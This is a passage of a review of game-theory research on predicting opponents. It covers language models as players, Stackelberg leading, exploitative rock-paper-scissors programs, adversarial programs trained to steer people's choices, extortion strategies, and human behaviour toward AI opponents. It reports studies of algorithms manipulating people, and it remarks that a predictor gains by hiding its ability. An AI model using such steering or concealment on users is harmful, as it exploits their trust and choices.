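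The human players barely changed their strategies when models joined the tournament. Dagaev and colleagues think these players relied on rules of thumb that suited the game whoever they were facing, so their success may not have come from predicting their opponents especially well.

### Training on human choices

Researchers can also train a system directly on records of what people chose. Wang and colleagues fitted both a neural network and the AlphaEvolve programs to the human rock-paper-scissors games, then tested them on games held back from the fitting. Both predicted people's moves about equally well, and better than a conventional behavioural model that combines learning from rewards with reasoning about the opponent. The program designed around people's games was worse at predicting language models than the programs designed around the models' own games, even after Wang and colleagues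 refitted its settings. Those programs were in turn worse at predicting people than the human program was. A method that predicts language models well may therefore predict people poorly. The human program also describes an average player of one game, and a skilled individual could play quite differently.

Other researchers have aimed for wider coverage. In 2025, Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they trained further on human behaviour to predict people's choices. The same year, Zhu and colleagues added machine learning to an existing model of how people play games. Wang and colleagues warn that the underlying model limits how well such a hybrid can predict. Zhu and colleagues also found that people get worse at finding a best response as games become more complex, a result that Ferraz and colleagues build on. A system that assigned each person a fixed level of reasoning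 would miss this decline.

General-purpose language models are less dependable stand-ins for people. Ferraz and colleagues cite work in which such models predicted the average effects of experimental treatments on people but systematically overestimated their size. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that making the output of Qwen 2.5 models with up to 32 billion parameters more random only spread their guesses around a single level of reasoning, whereas a human group contains people at several levels.

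The choice of model can matter even more when a game involves cooperation. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, play 38 games. The models had fairly similar scores for strategic depth, but their rates of cooperation in games like the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37 per cent of the time when they play the prisoner's dilemma once. A researcher who used GPT-5 Nano's choices to predict human behaviour would therefore greatly underestimate cooperation, while one who used Claude Opus 4.6's would greatly overestimate it.

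## When does predicting the other player pay, and when does it cost?

A player who accurately predicts the other's action can choose the best response to it. In some games, though, a player does better by committing to an action and leaving the other to respond. In a few, being known to predict perfectly leaves a player worse off.

### One step ahead

In Arad and Rubinstein's 11–20 game, each player receives the amount they ask for, plus 20 shekels if they ask for exactly one less than the other player. Suppose Ann asks for 19. Ben's best response is 18, which earns him 18 + 20 = 38. If he reasons three steps further and asks for 15, he gets only 15, which is less than the 20 he could have had without thinking about Ann. The best depth is one step above the opponent's, so Ben has to know roughly how deeply Ann reasons to benefit from his own depth.

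Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, found signs of the same pattern in GPT-4, a language model from 2023. They set its depth by having it predict each opponent's move before responding. In a guessing game with a target of 0.8 times the average, one player faced four opponents. Against opponents that modelled nobody, the player won 82 per cent of rounds when it took one step and 77 per cent when it took two. Against one-step opponents, the second step raised the win rate from 52 to 60 per cent. Each figure comes from ten games of ten rounds, so gaps of this size could be chance. The second step had a larger effect against one-step opponents in an auction game, where players bid for water to survive a ten-day drought. It lengthened average survival from 6.8 to 8.3 days, but made no difference against opponents that modelled nobody.

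A player rarely knows the opponent's depth beforehand. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, simulated four competitive games between agents with different orders of theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe and want. These orders nest much like levels of reasoning. First- and second-order theory of mind gave agents a clear advantage over less able opponents, but higher orders added less. *Agent-Based Models for Higher-Order Theory of Mind* (2014) reports the same pattern among agents that traded with one another. First-order agents made better offers, and second-order agents did better still because they allowed for competing offers that others might make.

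Sometimes deeper reasoning leads back to a move that a shallower player would make. In rock-paper-scissors, a level-3 player chooses the same move as a non-reasoner, and a level-4 player the same move as a level-1 player. In the 11–20 game, if everyone has reasoned their way down to 11, the best request is 20, which a non-reasoner makes anyway. Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, argued along these lines that a player who happens to have the right habit earns as much as one who works out the right move, and earns more if the effort of thinking is subtracted from the payoff. Mohlin (2009) modelled how the levels of reasoning evolve and found that, under plausible assumptions, different and relatively unsophisticated types survive together.

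### Leading instead of responding

A Stackelberg leader commits to a strategy first, knowing that the other player will observe it and choose the best response. The standard example is Cournot's model of two firms that sell the same product and choose how much to make.

Suppose production is free and the price is 1 − Q, where Q is the firms' total output. If the firms produce q₁ and q₂, firm 2 earns q₂(1 − q₁ − q₂), and its best response is q₂ = (1 − q₁)/2. When both choose at once, the only equilibrium is for each to produce 1/3. The price is then 1/3 and each firm earns 1/9.

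If firm 1 moves first, it can put firm 2's best response into its own profit:

q₁ × (1 − q₁ − (1 − q₁)/2) = q₁(1 − q₁)/2

Firm 1's profit is greatest when q₁ is 1/2. Firm 2 then produces 1/4 and the price falls to 1/4, so firm 1 earns 1/8 and firm 2 earns 1/16. Leading raises firm 1's profit by an eighth and cuts firm 2's by 44 per cent.

Firm 1 could not get this advantage from prediction alone, because it has to stick to an output that is not a best response to firm 2's. Once firm 2 has settled on 1/4, firm 1 would earn 9/64 instead of 1/8 by cutting its output to 3/8. If firm 2 expects that cut, it will produce more than 1/4 and firm 1's advantage will shrink.

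Firm 2 must also see what firm 1 has done. Bagwell showed in 1995 that even a slight chance of misreading the leader's move can remove the advantage of leading. If firm 2 is sure that firm 1 will make 1/3, it treats any sign of a larger output as an error and still makes 1/3 itself, so firm 1 gains nothing by expanding. Van Damme and Hurkens replied in 1997 that there is also an equilibrium in which players randomise, and that its outcome approaches the one with the full leader's advantage as errors become rarer. In laboratory markets, human followers often punish a leader who takes the full advantage, even when this lowers their own profit, so leaders would do better to produce less.

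### Steering a short-sighted opponent

In a repeated game, a player can become the leader without the right to move first. Suppose firm 2 always best-responds to firm 1's last output, and firm 1 produces 1/2 in every round. In the first round firm 2 still produces 1/3, so firm 1 earns 1/12. From then on firm 2 produces 1/4 and firm 1 earns 1/8. Compared with earning 1/9 every round, firm 1 loses 1/36 in the first round and gains 1/72 in each later round, so it is ahead from the fourth round.

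Economists call this strategic teaching. Schipper (2021), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, considers learning rules with two properties. The rules ignore the other player's payoffs, and if both players follow them, play leads to a Nash equilibrium in every finite game that has one in which neither player randomises. Against any such rule, a player who teaches can secure at least the leader's payoff, averaged over all games. One of Schipper's examples is the following game, with Rowena's payoff first.

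| | Colin plays left | Colin plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena plays top | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena plays bottom | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

Top is a dominant strategy for Rowena, and Colin's best response is to play right, so in equilibrium they get 13 each. If Rowena plays bottom every time, Colin learns to play left, and she then gets 15 while he gets 7. Colin could work out that she was playing bottom to influence him if he noticed that it is the worse move for her. But his rule doesn't use her payoffs, so he can't tell this game from one in which bottom is her best choice.

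People learn to do this to computers. In *Rage Against the Machines* (Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues, 2008), more than 600 people, most of them over the internet, played a 40-round Cournot game against a program. They knew that their opponent was a program but not which of five learning rules it followed. The price was 109 minus the two sides' total output, and each unit cost 1 to make. In equilibrium each side makes 36 units and earns 1,296, whereas a leader makes 54 units and earns 1,458, and the follower earns 729.

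People produced more than the program, and earned more, against four of the five rules. They pulled ahead almost at once against the rule that best-responded to their last move. They took longer against fictitious play, which responds to the whole record of past moves. First-time players still averaged slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 against both of these rules, while returning players averaged more. Internet players competed only for a place on a high-score table. Laboratory participants, who played for money, were less aggressive but still produced well above 36 units.

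One participant found something better than leading, a repeating cycle of four outputs. Leaving out the small random errors in the program's play, it works like this:

| Player's output | Program's output | Price | Player's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | 0 | −108 |
| 70 | 0 | 39 | 2,660 |
| 54 | 19 | 36 | 1,890 |
| 42 | 27 | 40 | 1,638 |

The participant floods the market at a small loss, which drives the program out in the next round, and then profits while the program gradually returns. This earns an average of 1,520 a round. The participant's explanation was "tricked him". Schipper's *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response* shows that the optimal strategy in this game is also a cycle and earns only 1,522.

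Dürsch and colleagues also simulated a player who knew the program's next move exactly, random errors included, and best-responded to it without thinking about later rounds. Repeat players outdid this perfect predictor against three of the rules, among them best response. They could not have predicted the program as well, but they allowed for their own influence on it. (Against fictitious play, the perfect predictor did better.)

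People failed to exploit the imitation rule, under which the program copied whichever of the two outputs had earned more in the previous round. Both sides sell at the same price, so the larger output earns more whenever there is a profit, and the program therefore copied every attempt to lead. If someone assumed the program would best-respond and produced 54 units, it would soon produce 54 too, and neither side would earn anything. Teaching therefore requires a fairly good idea of how the other player learns. Imitation is one of several learning rules that limit what an opponent can gain.

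### When it is better to follow

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. A player who has to show her side first always loses.

Leading can also be worse than following when firms compete on price. Suppose two firms sell similar products and have no production costs, and each sells a quantity equal to 1 minus its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, both charge 1 and earn 1. If one sets its price first, it charges 3/2, and the follower undercuts it at 5/4. Both earn more than when they set prices at the same time, but the follower gains more.

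| Game | Both choose at once | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | 1/9 each | 1/8 | 1/16 |
| Prices | 1 each | 9/8 | 25/16 |
| Matching pennies for a stake of 1, leader shows a side | 0 each | −1 | 1 |
| Matching pennies for a stake of 1, leader commits to a coin toss | 0 each | 0 | 0 |

Quantities here are strategic substitutes, meaning that a firm wants to produce less when its rival produces more. Prices are strategic complements, meaning that a firm wants to charge more when its rival does. Gal-Or (1985), in *First Mover and Second Mover Advantages*, proved that with two otherwise identical players, the leader earns more than the follower when their choices are strategic substitutes and less when they are complements. A firm that can predict its rival's price may therefore do best to wait and respond.

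In the last row of the table, a player who commits to tossing the coin, and lets the opponent see the commitment but not the toss, gives the opponent no advantage. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership Games with Convex Strategy Sets*, proved more generally that in a two-player game, a leader who can commit to probabilities does at least as well as in the equilibria of the simultaneous game. (Where the follower has several equally good responses, the result compares ranges of payoffs.) Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. The two-player result compares leading only with moving at the same time, so it doesn't rule out the follower doing even better, as in the price game.

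A player can do better by committing to probabilities than by committing to a single action. In Schipper's game, Rowena gets 15 by always playing bottom. If she plays top slightly less than half the time, left is still Colin's best response, and she averages almost 15.5. This works only if Colin learns her probabilities. Randomised security patrols that attackers can watch use the same idea.

### The paradox of omniscience

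A player who perfectly predicts the other's move and always plays the best response to it is in effect moving second, even if both players move at the same moment. Brams works this out for the game of Chicken in the 1983 chapter *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves*. Two drivers head straight for each other, and each can swerve or keep going. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the ordinary person's rank before the predictor's.

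| | Predictor swerves | Predictor drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| Person swerves | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| Person drives straight | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

If the predictor foresees that the person will drive straight, it swerves, which gives it the better of its two worst outcomes. If it foresees that the person will swerve, it drives straight. The person therefore gets 4 by driving straight and 2 by swerving, so a person who knows how the predictor will respond drives straight.

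Brams cast God as the predictor, and in the preface to *Superior Beings*, the book that contains the chapter, he warns that it is "emphatically not a scientific work". The argument requires perfect prediction but nothing else supernatural, though it applies to few games. Ferraz and colleagues gave language models 144 two-action games, which reduce to 78 if swapping the players does not count as a new game. Brams finds that the argument applies to six of these, including Chicken. In two others, the predicted player can also come out ahead, but the prediction prevents both players from reaching an outcome they would both prefer.

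Brams proposes solving the predictor's problem by letting the players move and countermove after their first choices. In Chicken, this can make it worthwhile for both to swerve. Jordan (2023), in *Game theory and omniscience*, objects that the paradox has no resolution in normal games, where each player chooses once. The objection seems right, since Brams avoids the paradox by changing the rules. A commenter on *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online discussion, concludes that a perfect predictor would refuse to play Chicken or would change the payoffs first.

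As Brams makes clear, the person's advantage depends on her knowing that she is being predicted. The predictor therefore gains by hiding its ability, because someone who thinks she is facing an ordinary driver may well swerve out of caution, which lets the predictor drive straight and get its best outcome.

She must also be able to hold to her choice. Bluffing does not work, because a perfect predictor will foresee that she will swerve. The predictor must also be unable to commit itself. If it has committed to driving straight whatever it foresees, and she knows this, her best response is to swerve. The predictor is then the leader, and its foresight does it no harm.

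Real predictors make mistakes, and these matter more when a crash would be worse. Suppose the ranks are payoffs and the prediction has probability a of being right, whatever the person does. Driving straight gives her 4a + (1 − a) on average, and swerving gives her 2a + 3(1 − a), so driving straight is better if a is above 1/2. If her payoff from a crash is −100 instead of 1, a has to be above 103/105, or about 98 per cent. Against a predictor that is right nine times in ten, driving straight is better only if her payoff from a crash is above −15.

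## Can algorithms exploit people in repeated games?

Small programs can beat most people at rock-paper-scissors over a few hundred rounds, because people have habits that show up in a table of their past moves. The margins vary a lot, and some programs that detect these habits still fail to exploit them. A program can also influence what people choose, either by controlling their rewards or by sticking to a strategy that makes cooperating the better option for them, even on unfair terms.

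### How a predictor profits from habits

Suppose Ann repeats her last move half the time and otherwise switches evenly between the other two. If she has just played rock, she will play rock again with probability 1/2, and paper or scissors with probability 1/4 each. Ben has noticed the habit and answers with paper, which beats rock, ties with paper and loses to scissors. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss costs 1, he gains on average

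1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × (−1) = 0.25 points a round.

Over 300 rounds, that puts him about 75 wins ahead.

A player can sometimes earn more by beating an opponent's second most likely move than by beating the most likely one. If Ann will play rock with probability 0.40, scissors with 0.35 and paper with 0.25, then playing paper against her earns 0.40 − 0.35 = 0.05 on average, while playing rock earns 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10.

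A program can find habits like Ann's with a Markov model, which predicts the next move from the last few. A model that uses one past move needs nine counts, one that uses two needs 27, and one that uses five needs 729. Models that use more past moves can capture more complex habits, but they learn slowly. There are 243 possible sequences of five moves, so in 300 rounds most will come up once or not at all.

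In 1953, before modern AI, Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a "mind-reading" machine he had built at Bell Labs to play a version of matching pennies. It distinguished eight situations, according to whether the player had won or lost each of the last two rounds and whether she had switched between them. If she had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine predicted that she would do it again. Otherwise it chose at random.

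Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-AI competing and winning against humans in iterated Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, combined several Markov models in one program. In the main version, the models used between one and five past moves, and in each round the program followed whichever model had scored best over the last five rounds. A larger version used up to ten past moves and scored the models over the last ten rounds. Fifty-two students each played 300 rounds for money, knowing that their opponent was an AI. The program beat more than 95 per cent of them, including one by 198 wins to 47.

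These students played rock slightly too often, a preference that *Negative outcomes evoke cyclic irrational decisions in Rock, Paper, Scissors* also reports. A program that always played paper would have finished only about 10 wins ahead on average, assuming that nobody noticed. The larger combined program finished 36 wins ahead on average against 11 of the students.

Combining the models may matter less than using the right amount of memory. Against the same 11 students' moves, the model using four past moves would have finished 48 wins ahead by itself, and those using eight or nine would have finished fewer than 10 ahead. (The students were reacting to the combined program, so they might have played differently against any single model.) But no single model was best against every student, and the combined program's results varied less from student to student than the four-move model's.

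Players in a larger sample lost by less. In *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* (Arai, Jacob and colleagues, 2025), online volunteers played 300 rounds against a program made of three perceptrons, which are very simple artificial neurons, that it adjusted after every round. The 298 volunteers who seemed to be paying attention finished 15.4 wins behind on average. Two players who choose at random will finish within 28 wins of each other about 95 per cent of the time, so many of the volunteers could not have told from the score that the program was exploiting them. Volunteers regained ground when they abruptly changed the rule they were following, because what the program had just learned about them was then out of date.

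### Which habits can people break?

People can break some habits much more easily than others. Brockbank and Vul (2021), in *Humans fail to outwit adaptive rock, paper, scissors opponents*, assigned 192 students to play 300 rounds each against one of eight programs, and told them nothing about their opponent. Each program tracked one kind of habit, used it to predict the student's next move, and played the move that would beat it. Brockbank and Vul ranked the programs by how many counts each had to keep.

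| What the program tracked | Counts | Who came out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| How the student's move relates to her own last move (same, one up or one down) | 3 | Students |
| How it relates to the program's last move | 3 | Students |
| What she does after each of her own moves | 9 | Neither |
| What she does after each of the program's moves | 9 | Students |
| What she does after a win, a loss or a tie | 9 | Neither |
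| What she does after each combination of both players' moves | 27 | Program |
| What she does after each pair of her own moves | 27 | Program |
| What she does after each combination of result and last shift | 27 | Program |

Students must have beaten the simplest programs by exploiting them, since random play only breaks even. For example, suppose Ann has mostly repeated her moves, so the program plays whatever beats her last one. After she plays rock, it plays paper, and she can win with scissors. It then plays rock, and she can win with paper. The program keeps predicting a repeat until these shifts outnumber her earlier repeats.

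Against the two most successful programs, only 8 of 46 students finished level or ahead. These programs also responded predictably to what they had counted, but a student would have had to keep track of 27 counts to exploit this. Brockbank and Vul point out that memory may not be the obstacle, because people might also have trouble using such a complicated pattern even when they can see it. An experiment that displayed the program's rule throughout the game could separate the two explanations.

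Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues found that the program that best described GPT-5.1's play also kept 27 counts. A current language model might therefore be able to trap people in the same way, although GPT-5.1 was playing against computer programs in that study.

Exploiters win less against people than records of people playing each other suggest. Brockbank and Vul had estimated from an earlier study of human pairs that an opponent exploiting these habits would finish about 40 to 90 wins ahead. The programs' averages ranged from about 50 wins behind to 50 ahead. The estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the programs' results, so they did show which habits would be hardest to break.

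People adapt to the opponent they face. Spiliopoulos (2008), in *Humans versus computer algorithms in repeated mixed strategy games*, had people play 100 rounds against each of three pattern-detecting programs. The players' moves became more random as the programs looked for longer patterns. People commonly repeat a move after a win and change it after a loss, but they largely dropped this habit when a program exploited it. Both changes were in the right direction but fell short of the best response.

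*Cognitive load and mixed strategies* (Duffy, Naddeo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people are easier to exploit when they have less attention to spare. The 130 students in the study had to remember a six-digit number in each of 50 rounds and a one-digit number in each of another 50. In every round, the student and a program each chose up or down. The student earned nothing if the choices matched, and otherwise earned 1 point for choosing up or 2 for choosing down. Her minimax strategy, the one with the best guaranteed payoff, was to choose up at random two-thirds of the time. This guaranteed her an average of 2/3 of a point per round whatever the program did.

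After adjusting for which program the students faced, Duffy and colleagues found that students earned about 0.03 points more per round when remembering six digits than when remembering one. Their earnings improved over the rounds only when they had one digit to remember. Duffy and colleagues suspect that students with spare attention experimented too much early on and never made up the loss.

These students lost more by failing to exploit predictable programs than by being exploited. Two of the programs tried to exploit them in half of the rounds after the first five. Students averaged 0.64 points against one of these, just under the 0.67 they could have guaranteed themselves, and 0.72 against the other. The remaining two programs followed fixed rules that students could have exploited. One chose up and down equally often at random, and a student who always played down would have averaged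 1 point against it. The other repeated up, down, down, and a student could have averaged 1.33 against it. Students averaged only 0.79 against each.

### Detecting an opening without profiting from it

A learning program can also miss chances to exploit a person, or detect them and gain nothing. In *Learning about Learning in Games through Experimental Control of Strategic Interdependence*, Shachat and Swarthout (2008) let pairs of people play each other for 23 rounds, then secretly replaced each person's opponent with a program. The programs used two standard models of how people learn, with settings that Shachat and Swarthout or earlier researchers had estimated from games between people. In most comparisons, the more a person strayed from equilibrium play, the further the program shifted towards its best response. The program detected these departures more sensitively than people did.

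Yet the programs never earned significantly more than people in the same role. In two of six comparisons they earned significantly less. They used a noisy best response, which economists call quantal response, choosing better actions more often but not always. One of the two models chooses the better of two actions with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−λd))

where d is the difference between the two actions' scores and λ sets how strongly the program responds to it. In one of the games, a player can take a safe 1 point or gamble on getting 2 points or nothing. Suppose the opponent's habits make the gamble pay off 60 per cent of the time, so that it is worth 1.2 points on average. If λd is 0.4, the program gambles in about 60 per cent of rounds and averages 1.12 points. Tossing a coin to decide would earn 1.10. Shachat and Swarthout describe an actual case where a person played safe every time, and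 the program chose its best response in only about 70 per cent of rounds.

A program that always best-responds can profit more from a person's habits, but it becomes easier to predict. Shachat and Swarthout review several experiments in which people beat programs based on fictitious play, which best-responds to the opponent's past moves. In one from 1967, people did even better when the program remembered only the last five rounds. So a program has to respond strongly enough to profit from a habit without letting the person work out its next move. Brockbank and Vul's most complex programs managed this because people could not follow the patterns behind their moves.

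### Steering people's choices

A program that controls what people see or earn can be used to steer their choices as well as predict them. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such programs in two stages. They first trained a neural network on records of people doing a task, so that it could predict what a person would do next. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer this simulated person towards a chosen goal. The adversary could train for hundreds of thousands of steps, which would have been impractical with real people. The researchers tested it on people only after this training.

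In the first task, a person repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face, worth one cent, if the chosen square carried a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares, if any, would carry a reward. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task. The 157 people who played against it chose the target 70 per cent of the time.

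The adversary did this through timing. In simulations, it rewarded the target at the start, until the simulated person was choosing it regularly. It then placed rewards on the other square when she was unlikely to choose it, so that they would count towards the 25 without her seeing them. Occasional rewards kept her choosing the target, and the adversary made them more frequent for a while if she switched to the other square. Some simulated people tended to return to the target after trying the other square and getting nothing, so the adversary put a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

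The adversary steered people by giving them a false impression of which square was better, but this did not necessarily cost them money. Someone who always chose the target would collect 25 rewards, as would someone who always chose the other square, and someone choosing at random would collect 25 on average.

The adversary's success also depended on a model of how people in particular learn. Dezfouli and colleagues trained another adversary against Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action from its rewards. It got Q-learning to choose the target 73 per cent of the time, but the simulated person only 58 per cent. The adversary trained for people got Q-learning to choose the target only 55 per cent of the time.

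The second task was to press a key when one shape appeared and hold back when another did. People had to hold back in a tenth of the 350 trials, and the adversary could choose only when these came. It placed more of them towards the end, when people were more prone to mistakes, without bunching them so closely that people would be on their guard. The 139 people in this group made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. This adversary followed a fixed plan and received no information about the person's responses.

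In the third task, a person received 20 units in each of ten rounds and could invest any part of them with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary decided how much to repay. Dezfouli and colleagues trained one version to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, cut its repayments sharply once people were investing, and kept everything in the last round. They trained another version to equalize the two sides' total earnings. For example, if someone invests 10 units, the adversary receives 30, and repaying 10 leaves both with 20. This version also repaid generously at first, because very small investments left too little to even out the earnings. Both versions achieved their goals better than a trustee that repaid at random. The same method can therefore benefit people or exploit them, depending on the goal its designers set.

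The way a machine learns can also affect the outcome, even without such a detailed model of the person. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2025), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, tested three learning algorithms that let a machine select which of several equilibria it and a human player would reach. But adapting quickly can give the person the advantage. In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024), faster adaptation by the AI moved play from the Nash equilibrium towards the outcome in which the human is the Stackelberg leader. The person's costs fell and the AI's stayed about the same. People had the same kind of advantage over the best-responding program in the Cournot game.

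### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

A program can also gain an advantage by not adapting. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) proved that a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma can force a fixed relation between the two players' average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortionate strategy uses this to claim most of the gains from cooperation, and it needs only the result of the last round, not a model of the opponent.

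In the usual version, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. The table gives the probability that a program cooperates in the next round under the extortionate strategy and under a generous one from the same family.

| Last round | Extortionate program | Generous program |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 69% | 100% |
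| Only the program cooperated | 0% | 18% |
| Only the person cooperated | 54% | 100% |
| Both defected | 0% | 36% |

Suppose a person always cooperates with the extortionate program. If c is the share of rounds in which the program cooperates, then in the long run c = 0.69c + 0.54(1 − c), which makes c about 0.64. The person averages 0.64 × 3 = 1.91 points, and the program averages 0.64 × 3 + 0.36 × 5 = 3.73. If she always defects, both end up with 1. By cooperating, she gains 0.91 points over mutual defection, while the program gains 2.73, three times as much. This ratio holds however she plays, so she can raise her own score only by raising the program's three times as much.

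Press and Dyson conclude that a player who only adapts towards higher scores will give in to the extortioner, and that only a player with a theory of mind can do better. Someone who understands the strategy can refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers a better split. This makes the game resemble an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division of money and both get nothing if the other rejects it.

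People often refuse to cooperate with programs that extort them. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students played 60 rounds against extortionate or generous programs, without being told that their opponent was a computer. The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. But people cooperated with them in only 34 per cent of rounds, compared with 68 per cent with the generous programs. The generous programs therefore earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones, even though they earned less than their human opponents.

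When a student cooperated 10 per cent less with the more extortionate program, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents. Although refusing to cooperate cost them money, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated in the last ten rounds. Hilbe and colleagues think fairness was an important reason, since both kinds of program gave people similar financial incentives to cooperate and were equally hard to work out.

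*Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that people succeeded in extorting each other only where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium. Elsewhere, their attempts made cooperation break down. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, people who extorted their partners outscored them but earned less than generous players, unless a €10 bonus made up the difference.

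Programs can succeed where these players failed if people have enough time and know they are playing a program. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) had 256 students play the two programs in the table for 60 or 500 rounds, and told only half of them that their opponent was a computer. Extortion outperformed generosity only among students who had been told and who played 500 rounds, where the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students' cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In half of these games, the program averaged more than the 3 points a round that steady mutual cooperation would have earned.

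Students who had not been told kept refusing even over 500 rounds, so time to learn was not enough by itself. Refusing makes some sense against a person, who may then offer better terms, but against a program whose strategy never changes, it only lowers the refuser's score.

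## Do people play differently when told the opponent is an algorithm?

People often play differently against a machine, but the direction of the change depends on the game. Learning that an opponent is a machine can change what people expect it to do and how much they mind taking advantage of it. In many experiments the machine also plays differently from a person, so it is hard to tell whether people are responding to being told it is a machine or to how it plays.

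### Lower guesses against language models

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play Nagel's guessing game in groups of three, with a target of two-thirds of the average and a £3 prize. Each student played once against two other students and later once against ChatGPT and Claude.

The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the language models. Half of the students guessed lower against the models, by an average of 18 points, while 38 per cent guessed higher, by an average of 7. Much of the drop came from guesses of 0, which 3 students made against people and 11 made against the models.

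Barak and Costa-Gomes used other tasks to pick out the strongest reasoners. These students had chosen 0 in at least one two-player game, where it is a dominant strategy. They could also find the winning number when they knew the others' guesses, and their own guesses fitted what they predicted others would do. About a third of them guessed 0 against the models, compared with about a tenth of the other students, though this difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. (The paper puts the size of the group at 12 in one place and 17 in another.)

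Of the 11 students who guessed 0 against the models, six explained that the models could reason their way to 0 or would already know the game. Another four expected the models to cooperate by choosing 0 so that all three players could share the prize. This is odd, because the prize is £3 however many people share it, and the players could share it by all choosing any one number. But these students had apparently noticed that 0 is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

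The game against the models always came after the games against people, so some students may have understood it better by then. In one of the four sessions, the matching game against people was the first game played. Without that session, the drop in the average guess shrinks from 6 points to 4 and is no longer statistically significant. The share guessing 0 still rises, from 6 to 17 per cent, but that rise is of borderline significance.

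The students who guessed 0 were wrong about ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2, which both chose 50. Any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50, so a student who guessed 29 against people could have won with 29 again. Newer models guess lower, and a guess of 0 can lose to them. When Alekseenko and colleagues recreated Nagel's game, Claude Sonnet 4 guessed 16.2 on average and GPT-4o guessed 22.0. If a student guesses 0 against opponents who choose those two numbers, she loses, because the target is 8.5 and 16.2 is slightly closer to it. If she guesses 10, the target is 10.7 and she wins easily.

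### Exploiting cooperative machines

In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which almost 2,000 people played a game once, against either a person or an AI. The AI copied the choices people make in the same game. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. If trusted, the second player chooses between 70 points each and 100 for herself with nothing for the first player.

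| Game | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected the AI to cooperate | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 56% | 55% | 74% | 78% |
| Trust, second player | 79% | 83% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 52% | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 67% | 70% | 69% | 56% |
| Stag Hunt | 78% | 79% | 86% | 80% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, with no statistically significant differences in expectations. But they cooperated less with the AI wherever they could profit from its cooperation. The second player in the Trust game is the clearest case, because she already knows that the first player has trusted her, so she has nothing left to predict. Being told that the other player was an AI must therefore have changed how she was willing to treat it.

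In the Stag Hunt, a player gets 100 points if both players cooperate and a guaranteed 50 if she defects, so someone who expects the AI to cooperate can beat it only by giving up 50 points. People cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person in this game, so a wish to beat machines probably does not explain the results in the other games. Guilt may explain part of those results. In a further game, where the other player had taken a risk purely to be kind, 43 per cent of people returned the kindness when that player was a person and 22 per cent when it was the AI. Those who exploited the AI reported less guilt than those who exploited a person.

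People may feel little guilt about taking points from a program because doing so may hurt nobody. Karpus and colleagues tested this explanation by telling some players that the AI earned money for an institution, but people still exploited it in the Trust game. They might be more considerate if the money went to someone in the room. March (2019) reviews 90 experiments with computer players in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*. In one of them, people contributed more to a shared fund when other participants received the computers' earnings.

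### Repeated play with a chatbot

A machine can retaliate only if it plays more than once. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas, either against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 or against one another. After each round, there was an 80 per cent chance of another. Each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 37 and the other player earned nothing.

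| Partner | Conversation | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 49% | 45% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before the first round | 84% | 81% |
| GPT-5.2 | Before every round | 85% | 83% |
| Another person | Before every round | 76% | 69% |

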